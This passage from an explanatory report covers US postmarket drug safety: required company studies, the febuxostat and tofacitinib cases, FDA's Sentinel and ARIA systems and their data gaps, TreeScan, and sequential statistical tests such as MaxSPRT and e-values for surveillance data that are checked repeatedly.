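Companies also have weak reasons to finish these studies quickly. They cannot sell a drug until they finish the trials needed for approval, but once it is approved, they earn money while the required study is unfinished. They pay for the study themselves, and its result may reduce sales. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* concludes that companies seem to have little to lose once a product is approved, and that regulators in both the US and the EU rarely use their powers to enforce the requirements. Siebert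 and colleagues are more cautious, and attribute delays partly to scientific complexity and other causes that companies cannot fully control.

### Whether the answers arrive in time

"Delayed" means only that a study is behind schedule. A study that finishes a year late may still answer its question before many people have taken the drug. But a study can also be on schedule and finish too late to help most of the people it concerns. Of the studies that FDA required in the 2020 fiscal year, 16% had not started four years later but were still on schedule.

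A more direct test is how soon regulators act on a harm. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 and recorded when FDA first withdrew each drug for safety reasons, added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label), or issued a safety communication. Overall, the time to this first action did not differ statistically significantly between drugs approved before and after the 2007 law took effect. But among drugs that had an action within five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

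Drugs approved with a required safety study also tended to have an earlier first safety action. The studies may not be the cause, because the FDA orders them for drugs it already has safety concerns about, and those drugs would probably have had earlier warnings anyway.

### Febuxostat, from approval letter to label change

Febuxostat (Uloric), a gout drug made by Takeda, is an example of how completing a required study can be useful. FDA refused to approve the drug in 2005 and again in 2006 because of concerns about heart risks, according to RAPS's *Public Citizen calls on FDA to withdraw Takeda*. In 2009 it approved the drug with a warning about possible cardiovascular events and required Takeda to run a large randomised trial.

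The new legal powers seem to have made approval possible. According to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Score One For FDAAA*, an FDA office director wrote in the review documents that staff felt the 2007 law let them approve drugs they would once have considered unapprovable. The required trial therefore partly replaced evidence that FDA had previously wanted before approval.

Takeda compared febuxostat with allopurinol, an older gout drug, in more than 6,000 patients who had both gout and cardiovascular disease. FDA first issued an alert about the results in November 2017. According to a summary by University of Utah pharmacists, 4.3% of patients on febuxostat died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 3.2% on allopurinol, and 7.8% died of any cause, compared with 6.4%. That is about 11 extra cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients, on top of the 32 expected with allopurinol. As with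 rosiglitazone, doctors would have had little chance of noticing the increase without a comparison group.

In February 2019, ten years after approving febuxostat (Uloric), FDA added a boxed warning about the risk of death (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Warns of Increased Risk of Death With Gout Medicine Uloric*). FDA also told doctors to reserve the drug for patients who cannot tolerate allopurinol or have not benefited from it. The campaign group Public Citizen had asked FDA to withdraw the drug, but FDA left it on the market. Takeda then had to carry out another study, *Drug Utilization Study to Describe the Pattern of Febuxostat Use in Relationship to Allopurinol* (2021), to find out how the new label affected prescribing.

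FDA acted on tofacitinib before the required trial ended. *FDA Approves Xeljanz* (2012) describes the trial, which FDA ordered when it approved the drug for rheumatoid arthritis in November 2012. It was to evaluate the long-term risks of heart disease, cancer and serious infections at two doses and with a comparison drug. In May 2019, FDA notified Pfizer, the manufacturer, that the label should include new information about blood clots and deaths among arthritis patients on the higher dose. FDA issued the notice about heart disease and cancer in August 2021, when it also sought warnings for other drugs of the same type.

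## How FDA's Sentinel System queries insurance records

Before FDA can order a company to run a safety study, it must decide whether it could answer the safety question itself from health records. FDA searches these records through Sentinel, which works mainly with insurance claims. A claim is the bill that a doctor, hospital or pharmacy sends to an insurer, and it lists the patient, the date, the diagnosis and the treatment or drug. In date order, a patient's claims show which drugs the patient received and which illnesses doctors treated afterwards.

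In April 2024, Sentinel had data on 128.7 million people with current insurance, more than the 100 million Congress had asked for. Including older records, its data covered more than 1.3 billion person-years, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the latest official review of the system.

### One question from start to finish

The drug ustekinumab (Stelara) dampens the immune system, which can make patients more vulnerable to serious infections. FDA approved it for the skin disease psoriasis in 2009. In September 2016, FDA extended the approval to Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and wanted to assess the risk of serious infection in patients taking the drug for Crohn's.

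FDA began with the sufficiency determination, its decision on whether ARIA can answer a given safety question. Staff check whether the records identify the right patients, the drug and a suitable comparison, the harm, and any other characteristics that could distort the result. They also check whether Sentinel's software can do the analysis. ARIA is insufficient if any check fails. Claims suit the ustekinumab question well because insurers pay for the drug, Crohn's disease has its own diagnosis codes, and a serious infection usually puts the patient in hospital. FDA judged ARIA sufficient and took on the study itself.

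Separate insurers and health systems, known as data partners, hold the claims on their own computers, each in its own format. Each partner therefore converts its data into the common data model, a set of tables with the same layout for every partner. The tables cover information including drugs dispensed, diagnoses and periods of enrolment. The enrolment dates are essential because the lack of a claim for an infection in March is evidence that a patient wasn't treated for one only if the insurer would have paid for treatment that month. Each partner also runs a program that checks more than 900 features of the converted data, then reviews any errors the program flags before anyone uses the data in a study.

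Because all partners use the same data layout, one analysis program works for every partner. The Sentinel Operations Center, which runs the system for FDA, keeps a set of reusable programs and adjusts their settings for each study, such as which codes count as a serious infection and how long to follow each patient. The center sends the program to the partners, who run it on their own computers and return only summary results. A partner might report that 50 of its 4,000 ustekinumab users were hospitalized with an infection, without revealing who they were. The center then combines the results and reports them to FDA.

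Analysts often use propensity scores to allow for differences between a drug's users and other patients. A patient's score is the estimated chance that a doctor would have chosen this drug instead of the comparison drug, given the patient's age, illnesses and earlier treatment. Analysts then compare patients with similar scores. The method corrects only for characteristics that appear in the records. If smokers are more likely to receive a drug and the claims do not show who smokes, the drug may appear to cause harms that smoking caused.

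FDA concluded from the ustekinumab results that the label already described the risk of infection in Crohn's patients adequately, and it took no further action.

### Questions that claims cannot answer

FDA found ARIA insufficient to assess 197 of the 330 safety concerns it considered between 2016 and 2021, or 60%, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). Through 2024, the total was 333 of 579, or 58%. The share was much higher for concerns that arose before approval, at 88% (165 of 187) between 2016 and 2021. These are the concerns for which ARIA could most often have spared a company a required study.

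These figures lean towards questions serious enough to justify ordering a study, because FDA generally documents why ARIA is insufficient only when it issues a postmarketing requirement. It issues most requirements at approval. Even so, ARIA has replaced few company studies. By the end of 2024, FDA had judged it sufficient to replace a required study for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs. FDA had finished assessing 16 of these risks, which concerned only four products. Eight of the 16 were risks of one product, an alcohol injection for a heart condition.

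The table lists the main reasons FDA recorded from 2022 to 2024. It leaves out concerns about unexpected harms in pregnancy, and one concern can count in several rows.

| What ARIA lacked | Safety concerns | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 | Link claims to electronic health records |
| Codes that identify a condition adequately | 43 | Often none, because health records use the same codes |
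| A validated method of finding a condition from its codes | 25 | Check the codes against patients' medical records |
| Details that appear only in doctors' notes | 25 | Software that extracts facts from text |
| Long enough records | 25 | Link a patient's records from different sources |
| Another source of data, such as dental records or causes of death | 21 | New links, at considerable cost |
| Use of medicines bought without a prescription | 9 | Unlikely within the current system |
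| Enough patients | 3 | None while few people take the drug or the harm is very rare |

A shortage of patients was a reason in only three cases. Sentinel is big enough to overcome the main weakness of clinical trials, but its records often contain too little detail about each patient. Adding 50 million people with the same kind of claims would not fix most of these problems.

Inaccurate codes also tend to make a drug's harms look smaller. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a disease, and the codes flag 100 non-users as having the disease when only 50 of them do. In an equally large group of users, the codes would flag 100 real cases and 50 false ones. Analysts would count 150 cases against 100, so the doubled risk would look like a 50% increase.

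FDA sometimes rejects even a fairly accurate method of finding a disease in claims. One validated method detects progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and serious brain infection, and about 90% of the patients it flags have the disease. FDA still judged ARIA insufficient for eight concerns about this infection. The agency wanted either a review of the patients' medical records or a method developed specifically in people with multiple sclerosis, the group it was worried about.

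*Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* reports that ARIA works best for blood clots, which insurance claims identify reliably. The most common gaps in those years involved harms to a pregnancy or unborn child, followed by cancer and death.

**Pregnancy.** A mother and her baby have separate insurance records, which analysts must link before they can connect a drug taken in pregnancy with a birth defect. A drug's effect can depend on the week of pregnancy in which the woman took it, but claims show when she gave birth more clearly than when she became pregnant. FDA often wants to look for any harm to the child, while most ARIA studies test for harms chosen in advance.

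Sentinel now includes 11.8 million deliveries with linked records for mother and child, more than twice as many as in 2022. The increase came mainly from adding data from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which pays for about 42% of US births. Even this number can be too small for a new drug. If 1 in 10,000 of these mothers had taken it, there would be about 1,180 exposed pregnancies. A birth defect that normally affects 1 baby in 1,000 would occur about once on average in that group, so even a doubled risk would be very hard to detect.

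ARIA can be useful when the suspected harm is specific and enough women have taken the drug. In 2019, a register of pregnant women who had taken modafinil or armodafinil, two drugs for excessive sleepiness, suggested a higher rate of heart defects in their babies. The register was small, so FDA used ARIA to check. Two analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no link with heart defects, and a later one found no link with other malformations.

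**Cancer.** Many cancers take years to develop, and Americans often change insurers. Sentinel has 371 million patient identifiers, with an average of about 3.5 years of records for each. A cancer that appeared ten years after treatment would often be recorded by a different insurer and not linked to the drug. FDA has nevertheless judged ARIA sufficient to study lymphoma in users of three psoriasis drugs and kidney cancer in users of the diabetes drug canagliflozin. All four studies were still in progress at the end of 2024.

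**Death.** When a patient dies at home, there may be no final bill, and the insurer's records may show only that coverage ended. Even if the insurer knows about the death, it may not know the cause. A study of heart risks that counts only the heart attacks treated in hospital therefore misses people who died before they got there. An increase in cardiovascular deaths, like the one Takeda's trial of febuxostat revealed, would have been hard to find in ordinary claims. FDA has since linked several of its largest datasets to the National Death Index, the national register of deaths, which raised the number of records with a cause of death from 4.2 million to about 82.4 million.

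To address other gaps, FDA has built a second network that links claims to electronic health records. It offers more detail but covers far fewer patients, about 25 million. Much of the detail is in doctors' notes, which software reads with uneven success. In one project, software scored about 0.77 at finding suicide attempts and 0.31 at finding sleep-related behaviours, on a scale where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms.

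### Searching for harms that nobody suspects

In the ustekinumab study, FDA knew which harm to look for. The Act of 2007 also required a way to find unexpected harms, and FDA now searches for them with TreeScan, a free program that tests many diagnoses at once.

Testing each diagnosis separately would produce too many false alarms. If analysts tested 2,000 unrelated diagnoses for a harmless drug at the usual 5% threshold, about 100 would look like harms by chance. TreeScan avoids this by arranging the diagnosis codes in a tree. A broad branch such as diseases of the circulation divides into narrower ones such as diseases of the brain's blood vessels, which divide into individual diagnoses. At every point on the tree, the program compares the number of cases among the drug's users with the number expected. The expected number can come from users of a similar drug or from the same patients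 at other times.

The program then gives each excess a score. In one version, the score for c cases when e were expected is

c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)

Suppose five related diagnoses each have 4 cases when 2 were expected. Each diagnosis scores only about 0.8, which could easily be chance. The branch that contains all five has 20 cases when 10 were expected, and scores about 3.9. Scanning the tree can therefore detect a harm that doctors record under several different codes.

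The program sets the threshold for an alert by generating many random datasets in which the drug has no effect and recording the highest score anywhere on the tree in each one. A score in the real data raises an alert only if it is higher than the top score in at least 95% of the random datasets. A harmless drug then has about a 5% chance of producing any alert, however many diagnoses the analysts test. This holds only if the comparison is fair, because the program treats an excess caused by the illness that led to the prescription the same as one caused by the drug.

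FDA ran three pilots in 2022, covering semaglutide (for diabetes and obesity), erenumab (for migraine) and a version of filgrastim (which raises white blood cell counts). The semaglutide alerts included the known side effects of nausea, diarrhoea and constipation. They also included obesity and sleep apnoea, which were probably reasons for taking the drug or common conditions among the people who take it. One erenumab alert concerned a group of diseases of the brain's blood vessels, but FDA examined the patients' histories and found little reason to suspect the drug. The filgrastim alerts were mainly about muscle and joint symptoms. FDA took no further action on any of the pilot alerts.

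FDA has since made these searches routine and extended them to five more products. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that two searches have produced alerts that FDA investigated as possible new safety signals. FDA closed both investigations after a preliminary review, so TreeScan has not yet led to a warning about a previously unknown harm.

Eight products are too few to judge the method, and several may have had no undiscovered harm to find. The searches picked up known side effects, which is encouraging, but *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* points out that good results on established side effects may not carry over to new ones, because doctors record the two differently. A doctor who expects nausea from a drug, for example, is more likely to ask about it and write it down.

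The pilots also excluded cancer and harms in pregnancy, two areas where ARIA is already weak. FDA chose drugs with at least 25,000 new users. Among 25,000 users, a drug that harms 1 in 10,000 would cause only about 2.5 cases, too few to raise an alert unless the harm almost never occurs in other people.

### What FDA has done with the results

FDA worked on 86 studies in Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. The results contributed to four label changes, one product withdrawal, five reviews of applications for approval and two meetings of outside advisers. In 17 studies, FDA concluded that it did not need to act at the time.

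Some of the 86 studies were meant to develop new methods or describe how doctors use a drug, not to test whether a drug causes harm. During a shortage of injectable methotrexate in 2023, for example, FDA used Sentinel to check whether children with cancer were still receiving it, and found little change. Sentinel can also help before approval. When a company applied to sell sotagliflozin for type 1 diabetes, FDA measured how often patients with this disease developed a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood after starting similar drugs. It presented the results to its advisers, who voted 11 to 3 that the evidence did not show the benefits outweighed the risks.

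FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting between the agency and drug companies, lists the totals since 2016: 784 completed analyses, 12 label changes, four public safety communications and one withdrawal. Sentinel data also contributed to FDA's decisions to end the special safety programmes for clozapine and alosetron. The number of studies is far smaller than 784, because one study usually involves several analyses. From 2022 to 2024, FDA published 221 analyses from 93 studies.

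Twelve label changes in almost ten years is a small number compared with what passive surveillance has produced. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), by Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues, examined 603 possible signals that FDA identified from adverse event reports between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, FDA had resolved 413 of them, and 319 had led to label changes. Most of FDA's safety work therefore still starts with these reports, despite the weaknesses that Sentinel was meant to overcome.

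FDA can also use the two sources together. It came across a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking nadolol, a heart drug of the beta-blocker class, for a growth of blood vessels in the skin. FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children were taking beta-blockers and how often this happened. It then combined the results with adverse event reports, other published cases and data from poison centres. All beta-blocker labels now warn about low blood sugar in children and in patients who cannot describe their symptoms.

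Dhodapkar and colleagues also checked whether other public evidence supported FDA's actions on the signals from 2014 and 2015. Of the 76 signals that FDA had resolved, only four (5%) had a relevant Sentinel assessment, and none of the four corroborated FDA's action. This is weak evidence about Sentinel's accuracy, because four cases are too few and the signals date from before FDA began using ARIA in 2016. The low coverage is more informative, because the researchers searched for assessments as late as December 2021.

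Other published research also gave limited support, corroborating FDA's action for 17 of the 57 signals it acted on. The researchers did not count case reports as corroboration, and they accept that a comparative study is unlikely when a harm is very rare. They also note that FDA staff can see information that outsiders cannot (Schneider, 2022, *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA’s regulatory safety actions*). FDA may therefore have had good reasons for its decisions, but doctors and patients could not check them.

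### When a study finds nothing

FDA argues that reassuring findings are also useful results. Its Sentinel Initiative website lists reassuring data about new safety concerns among the ways the studies contribute to regulation. The argument has merit, because a false suspicion can lead patients to stop taking a drug that helps them, and a label full of doubtful warnings makes the important ones harder to find. If a study in ARIA resolves the concern, the company also avoids having to run a required study that could take years.

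However, a study that finds no increase in risk is reassuring only if it could have detected one. If 10 cases would be expected among a drug's users at the background rate and the study finds 10, the true risk could still be as much as 84% above the background rate, using a 95% confidence interval. If 100 cases are expected and the study finds 100, it excludes any increase above about 22%. Inaccurate codes weaken the reassurance further, because they make real differences look smaller. A count of 17 studies that ended without action therefore does not show how many harms FDA ruled out.

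FDA does not always treat a negative result from Sentinel as decisive. It used Sentinel to study lung disease in people taking vedolizumab or natalizumab for inflammatory bowel disease, and saw no increased risk. It still added lung disease to the label after considering adverse event reports and other evidence, according to HealthVerity, a company that supplies data to Sentinel. That decision was reasonable if the reports described convincing individual cases.

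### How long a study takes

ARIA studies often take "a matter of months, rather than several years", according to the Sentinel Initiative website. The comparison is with studies that need custom-built programs. It is plausible because the data and software are ready before anyone asks the question. But those months cover only the analysis, and the wait from the original question to FDA's decision can be much longer.

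FDA approved ustekinumab for Crohn's disease in 2016 and completed the infection study at least six years later, in 2023 or 2024 (FDA's assessment gives both years). It approved the drug for ulcerative colitis, another bowel disease, in October 2019, and the matching study was still unfinished more than five years later.

Like companies that study health records, FDA must often wait for enough patients to take a drug. At the end of 2024, it was still monitoring uptake for seven drugs to see whether the planned ARIA studies were feasible.

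Concerns that arise after a drug is in wide use should be quicker to study, but some also take years. Between 2022 and 2024, FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 11 newly identified signals, three of which dated from 2018 or 2019. One concerned inflammation of small blood vessels in the skin in people taking a group of blood thinners that already had many users. FDA can repeat an analysis as new data arrive instead of waiting for one final result, and has tested this approach on COVID-19 treatments.

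### Smaller ambitions and an uncertain successor

Part of Sentinel's budget comes from fees that drug companies pay FDA. FDA and the companies renegotiate these fees every five years, and the current agreement runs to September 2027. When talks on the next one began in November 2025, FDA asked for enough money to maintain Sentinel but not to expand it. Citeline's *‘Hard Truths’ For Sentinel* reports that the agency will concentrate on what the law explicitly requires, partly because of its budget. FDA and the companies call this approach "back-to-basics."

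FDA also plans to replace the current system with a new version, Sentinel 3.0. At a meeting on 20 November 2025, FDA described two main changes. The data will move from the partners' computers to one central platform, and FDA's own staff will be able to analyse them directly. This could shorten studies, because FDA would no longer have to send each program to every partner and wait for the results. FDA also plans to include more laboratory results and doctors' notes, which would address some of the most common reasons for insufficiency.

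The plan has risks, too. Partners currently control their patients' records, and some may be less willing to share them with a central platform. FDA will also need enough analysts of its own. It proposed using some of the fee money for 10 staff posts to replace contractors. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, estimates that the current contract supports an average of 113 full-time workers. The two numbers do not cover the same work, because the contractors also maintain the existing network, but FDA would be taking on a large operation with few new posts.

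The companies want more information about why FDA finds ARIA insufficient, since each such decision can mean they have to pay for a study. They expected ARIA to replace more of these studies as the system matured. On 10 December 2025, FDA told them that most of the problems come from the limits of claims data and gaps in methods, and that its work with electronic health records had shown that many of them can be solved. It added that the lessons would be useful even if the network it had built for this work did not continue in its present form. The companies also complained that their fees were meant to add to government funding for Sentinel, not replace it. The two sides had not agreed on funding for Sentinel 3.0 by mid-December, and in January 2026 they were still negotiating what FDA would promise in return for the fees.

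The current agreement provided $14 million for five projects on safety in pregnancy, and FDA is not seeking more money for them. The projects are due to finish by September 2027, and by then FDA must also have a standard procedure for deciding which drugs need a pregnancy study. Whether the results improve monitoring will depend on how much of the work FDA can continue without dedicated funding.

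In the meantime, the old system runs on a temporary contract. In March 2026, FDA awarded Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a contract worth up to $31.7 million without competition because it believed no other organisation could do the work, according to HigherGov's *75F40126C00029* (2026). The first term ran to 28 September 2026, and FDA could extend the contract until September 2027. By then, FDA will need a working replacement or another extension.

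## Statistical tests for data that are checked repeatedly

Active surveillance finds a harm early only if analysts check the records while people are still starting to use the product. After a new vaccine comes into use, some programmes test health records for chosen harms every week or month, a practice called rapid cycle analysis. Each extra check raises the chance that a harmless product will look dangerous at some point, so these programmes need statistical tests designed for repeated use.

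### Why an ordinary test fails

If a product does no harm and analysts test the data only once, an ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If they test repeatedly as data accumulate and act on the first significant result, that chance grows with each test. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates how much it grows in trials that compare two equally good treatments, and how strict each test must be to keep the overall chance at 5%.

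| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level each test needs to keep the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five tests on separate sets of data would give a 23% chance of a false alarm. The chance here is lower because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones. With 100 such tests, about as many as two years of weekly checks, the chance is 37%. With 1,000 it is 53%, and if the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain.

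Pocock proposed fixing the number of tests in advance and applying the stricter level each time. He illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, the difference in response was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter 1.58% level, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit an earlier two-page note by McPherson with explaining the problem to doctors in terms they could understand.

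### Wald's test and the size of the harm

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, compares how well two explanations fit the data collected so far. Manufacturers used it to check the quality of wartime production, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

Suppose analysts have counted c events among a product's users and would expect μ events at the background rate. One explanation is that the product does not affect the risk. The other is that it multiplies the risk by R, the relative risk. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of seeing exactly c events is

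- e^(−μ) × μ^c / c! if the product has no effect
- e^(−Rμ) × (Rμ)^c / c! if it multiplies the risk by R

Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, e^((1−R)μ) × R^c. Its logarithm is

(1 − R)μ + c × ln R

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by ln R with each event that occurs and falls by R − 1 for each event expected. Analysts recalculate it as data arrive. If it crosses an upper limit, they declare a signal. If it crosses a lower limit, they conclude that the product does not raise the risk by a factor of R. Otherwise, they keep monitoring.

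This test has a weakness for safety surveillance because analysts must choose R in advance, and nobody knows which value to choose when a product is new. Suppose a product triples the risk. With R = 3, the logarithm rises by about 1.3 on average for every expected event. With R = 1.2, it rises by only 0.35, so a signal takes almost four times as long. With R = 10, it falls by about 2.1, and the analysts will probably conclude that there is no harm.

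### The maximized test

The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for vaccine surveillance, avoids this choice. At each check, the analysts use whichever value of R above 1 fits the data best. To find it, they differentiate the logarithm with respect to R and set the result to zero:

−μ + c/R = 0, so R = c/μ

The best-fitting relative risk is simply the observed count divided by the expected count. Substituting it gives the log likelihood ratio (LLR):

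LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

This formula applies when c is greater than μ. Otherwise there is no excess and the LLR is zero. TreeScan uses the same formula to score an excess of cases. Its threshold is set to allow for testing many diagnoses, while the MaxSPRT threshold allows for checking one outcome many times.

If 12 events have occurred and 5 were expected, the best-fitting relative risk is 2.4, and

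LLR = 5 − 12 + 12 × ln 2.4 ≈ 3.51

Whether this is a signal depends on the critical value, the threshold that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. As with TreeScan, the threshold depends on the highest scores that a harmless product would reach by chance. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact values.

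The critical value rises with the planned length of surveillance, T, because a longer programme allows more chances for a false alarm. Analysts measure T in expected events instead of months. If 1 user in 10,000 would have the event even without the medicine, T = 20 corresponds to 200,000 users.

For T = 10, the critical value is 3.468, so 12 events against 5 expected is a signal. For T = 12, it is 3.512, and the same data fall just short. For T = 20, it is 3.628, and the analysts would need a thirteenth event. In a single test, the result would be highly significant, since chance alone would produce 12 or more events only about 0.5% of the time. The critical value rises with T because a longer programme gives the analysts more opportunities to mistake chance for a signal. They must therefore fix T before they see the data.

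### Power, speed and the minimum number of events

MaxSPRT can raise a signal very early. With T = 20, a single event is enough if fewer than about 0.01 events were expected. At a background rate of 1 in 10,000, one case among the first 100 or so users would trigger an alarm. Few regulators would want to act on one case, so analysts can require a minimum number of events, M, before declaring a signal. This prevents some early false alarms, which allows a lower critical value once the minimum is reached. With T = 20 and M = 4, the critical value falls from 3.628 to 3.176, and 12 events against 5 expected becomes a signal again.

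The table gives some of Kulldorff and Silva's results. All the designs have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Power is the chance of detecting a real harm, and the last column gives the average number of expected events by the time a signal appears.

| Planned length (T) | Minimum events (M) | Critical value | Power if risk rises by 50% | Power if risk doubles | Average time to signal if risk doubles |
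|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.297 | 19% | 45% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.468 | 28% | 69% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.628 | 45% | 92% | 7.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.288 | 49% | 94% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 2.998 | 53% | 95% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.717 | 56% | 96% | 7.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.820 | 80% | >99.9% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.952 | 98% | >99.9% | 9.3 |

The short times in the first two rows are misleading because they count only the programmes that raised a signal. With T = 5, more than half of the programmes would miss a doubled risk. Planning for a longer programme greatly increases the power and only modestly lengthens the wait for a signal. With T = 20, a signal for a doubled risk appears on average after about 14 events, roughly half of them caused by the product.

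Kulldorff and Silva argue that analysts doing surveillance, unlike those running a clinical trial, should care most about power and then about speed. A trial needs to limit its size because recruiting patients is expensive, and a short delay in finding a harm affects only the patients in the trial. A surveillance system costs little to keep running, but people throughout the country are using the product while analysts look for a signal. Requiring three to six events improves both power and speed for many sizes of risk, and they suggest four to anyone who wants a single number.

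Deliberately waiting for more data before the first test is a worse idea. With T = 20, waiting until 10 events are expected raises the power to detect a doubled risk from 92% to 97%, but it also raises the average time to signal from 7.0 to 10.8 expected events. The delay does far more harm when the product is very dangerous. If the product multiplies the risk by ten, analysts who test from the start detect the problem after an average of 0.28 expected events, or about three actual cases, while those who wait would see about 100 cases before their first test.

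These figures describe ideal data, and there is less evidence from real records. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Brown and colleagues tested MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. They looked for well-documented harms of five drugs, including rofecoxib, and found them for four. They found no signal for two other drugs that should have raised none. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which harms to look for.

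### When the background rate is uncertain

The Poisson version of MaxSPRT treats the expected count, μ, as known exactly, but analysts usually estimate it from past records. If they based an estimate of 5 on only 25 earlier cases, chance alone could make it wrong by about 40%, so the true expected count might be 7. The LLR for 12 events would then be about 1.5 instead of 3.5.

The conditional version treats the historical count as uncertain too. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, report that statisticians prefer it when the historical group is less than five times the size of the group to be monitored. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gives exact critical values for this version.

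Analysts can also avoid historical rates by using the binomial version. In a matched design, they compare users with similar people who did not use the product during the same period. In a self-controlled design, they compare each person's risk period with other periods in the same person's life. They then ask what share of all the events fell in the exposed group or the risk period. If z is the ratio of comparison time to risk time, the expected share is

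p = 1 / (1 + z/R)

Suppose the risk period is days 1 to 28 after vaccination and the comparison period is days 29 to 84, so z = 2. If the vaccine is harmless, a third of the events should fall in the risk period. If it doubles the risk, half of them should. When c of n events fall in the risk period and p is the share expected without any harm, the log likelihood ratio is

LLR = c × ln(c/(np)) + (n − c) × ln((n − c)/(n(1 − p)))

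As before, it is zero if the risk period has no excess.

The binomial version needs more evidence to raise a signal. Suppose 12 events occur among users and 5 among an equal number of matched non-users. The LLR is about 1.5, compared with 3.5 when 5 was a known expected count, because the 5 is now also subject to chance. This difference would not be significant in a single ordinary test. The advantage is that the comparison group lives through the same seasons and epidemics as the users. With equal groups, the binomial test also cannot raise a signal from one or two events, because even the first four events would all occur among users by chance 1 time in 16, which is more than 5%.

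### Checking at planned intervals

Data often arrive in batches, and some programmes test only a few times, at planned intervals. These programmes can use group sequential methods, such as the one Pocock designed for clinical trials. An alpha spending plan divides the 5% overall chance of a false alarm, called alpha, among the tests.

Silva and Maro give an example with the 28-day risk period described above. The analysts plan two tests and allow at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on the first, by which time four events have occurred. If the vaccine is harmless, the chance that all four fall in the risk period is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, and the chance that at least three do is 11.1%. The analysts therefore declare a signal only if all four do. Otherwise, they wait for the second test, by which time three more events have occurred, and declare a signal if at least five of the seven fall in the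 risk period. The total chance of a false alarm over both tests is 4.9%.

*Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2015) reports that surveillance programmes have used both continuous and group sequential testing, without agreement on when each is better. For a fixed planned length of surveillance, fewer tests give more power to detect a harm, because each test uses up part of the allowed probability of a false alarm. But a harm that becomes clear just after one test is not reported until the next one.

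### Tests without a planned end

If a MaxSPRT programme ends with suggestive data, analysts cannot continue testing with the same critical value, because it allowed only for the planned length. Anytime-valid methods remove this restriction by controlling the false alarm rate however often analysts check the data and whenever they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of reform in statistics, calls these methods the most technically novel development of the period.

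These methods rely on e-values, which the review explains as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the product is harmful, at odds that would be fair if it were harmless. If it is harmless, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and a result Ville proved in 1939 implies that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Analysts who declare a signal when the e-value reaches 20 therefore have an overall false alarm chance of no more than 5%, however long they keep checking.

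Wald's likelihood ratio for a fixed R is a bet of this kind. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the resulting test is the same as Wald's without the lower limit. With 12 events against 5 expected, a bet on R = 2 would have turned $1 into $27.60, which is enough for a signal. A bet on R = 1.5 would have turned it into $10.65, and one on R = 4 into $5.13. A gambler who did not know the size of the harm could have split the dollar equally between the three bets and would have $14.46, which is not yet enough for a signal.

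The comparison also explains why MaxSPRT needs a higher threshold. Its likelihood ratio in this example is 33, more than any of the three bets earned, because it equals what a gambler would have won by picking the best value of R after seeing the results. To make up for this, the ratio must reach about 38 instead of 20 when T = 20.

Allowing analysts to stop at any time can reduce a test's power. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials in which analysts checked the results 20 times at equal intervals. A group sequential test detected an effective treatment in 86.1% of trials, and an e-value test in 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the e-value test had more power. E-values may therefore suit weekly surveillance, but the simulations tested for a treatment's benefits in randomised trials, not rare harms in health records, and did not include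 MaxSPRT. Sokolova and Sokolov also warn that a badly chosen bet can have very little power, and that regulators have limited experience with e-values.

Surveillance programmes still mostly use the older tests. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 rapid cycle studies of vaccines and found that 61% used some version of MaxSPRT. More than half of the studies tested the data every week.

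### Errors that the tests do not correct

All of these tests protect against false alarms that arise by chance. Faults in the data or an unfair comparison can still cause false alarms, and can cause more of them than repeated testing does.

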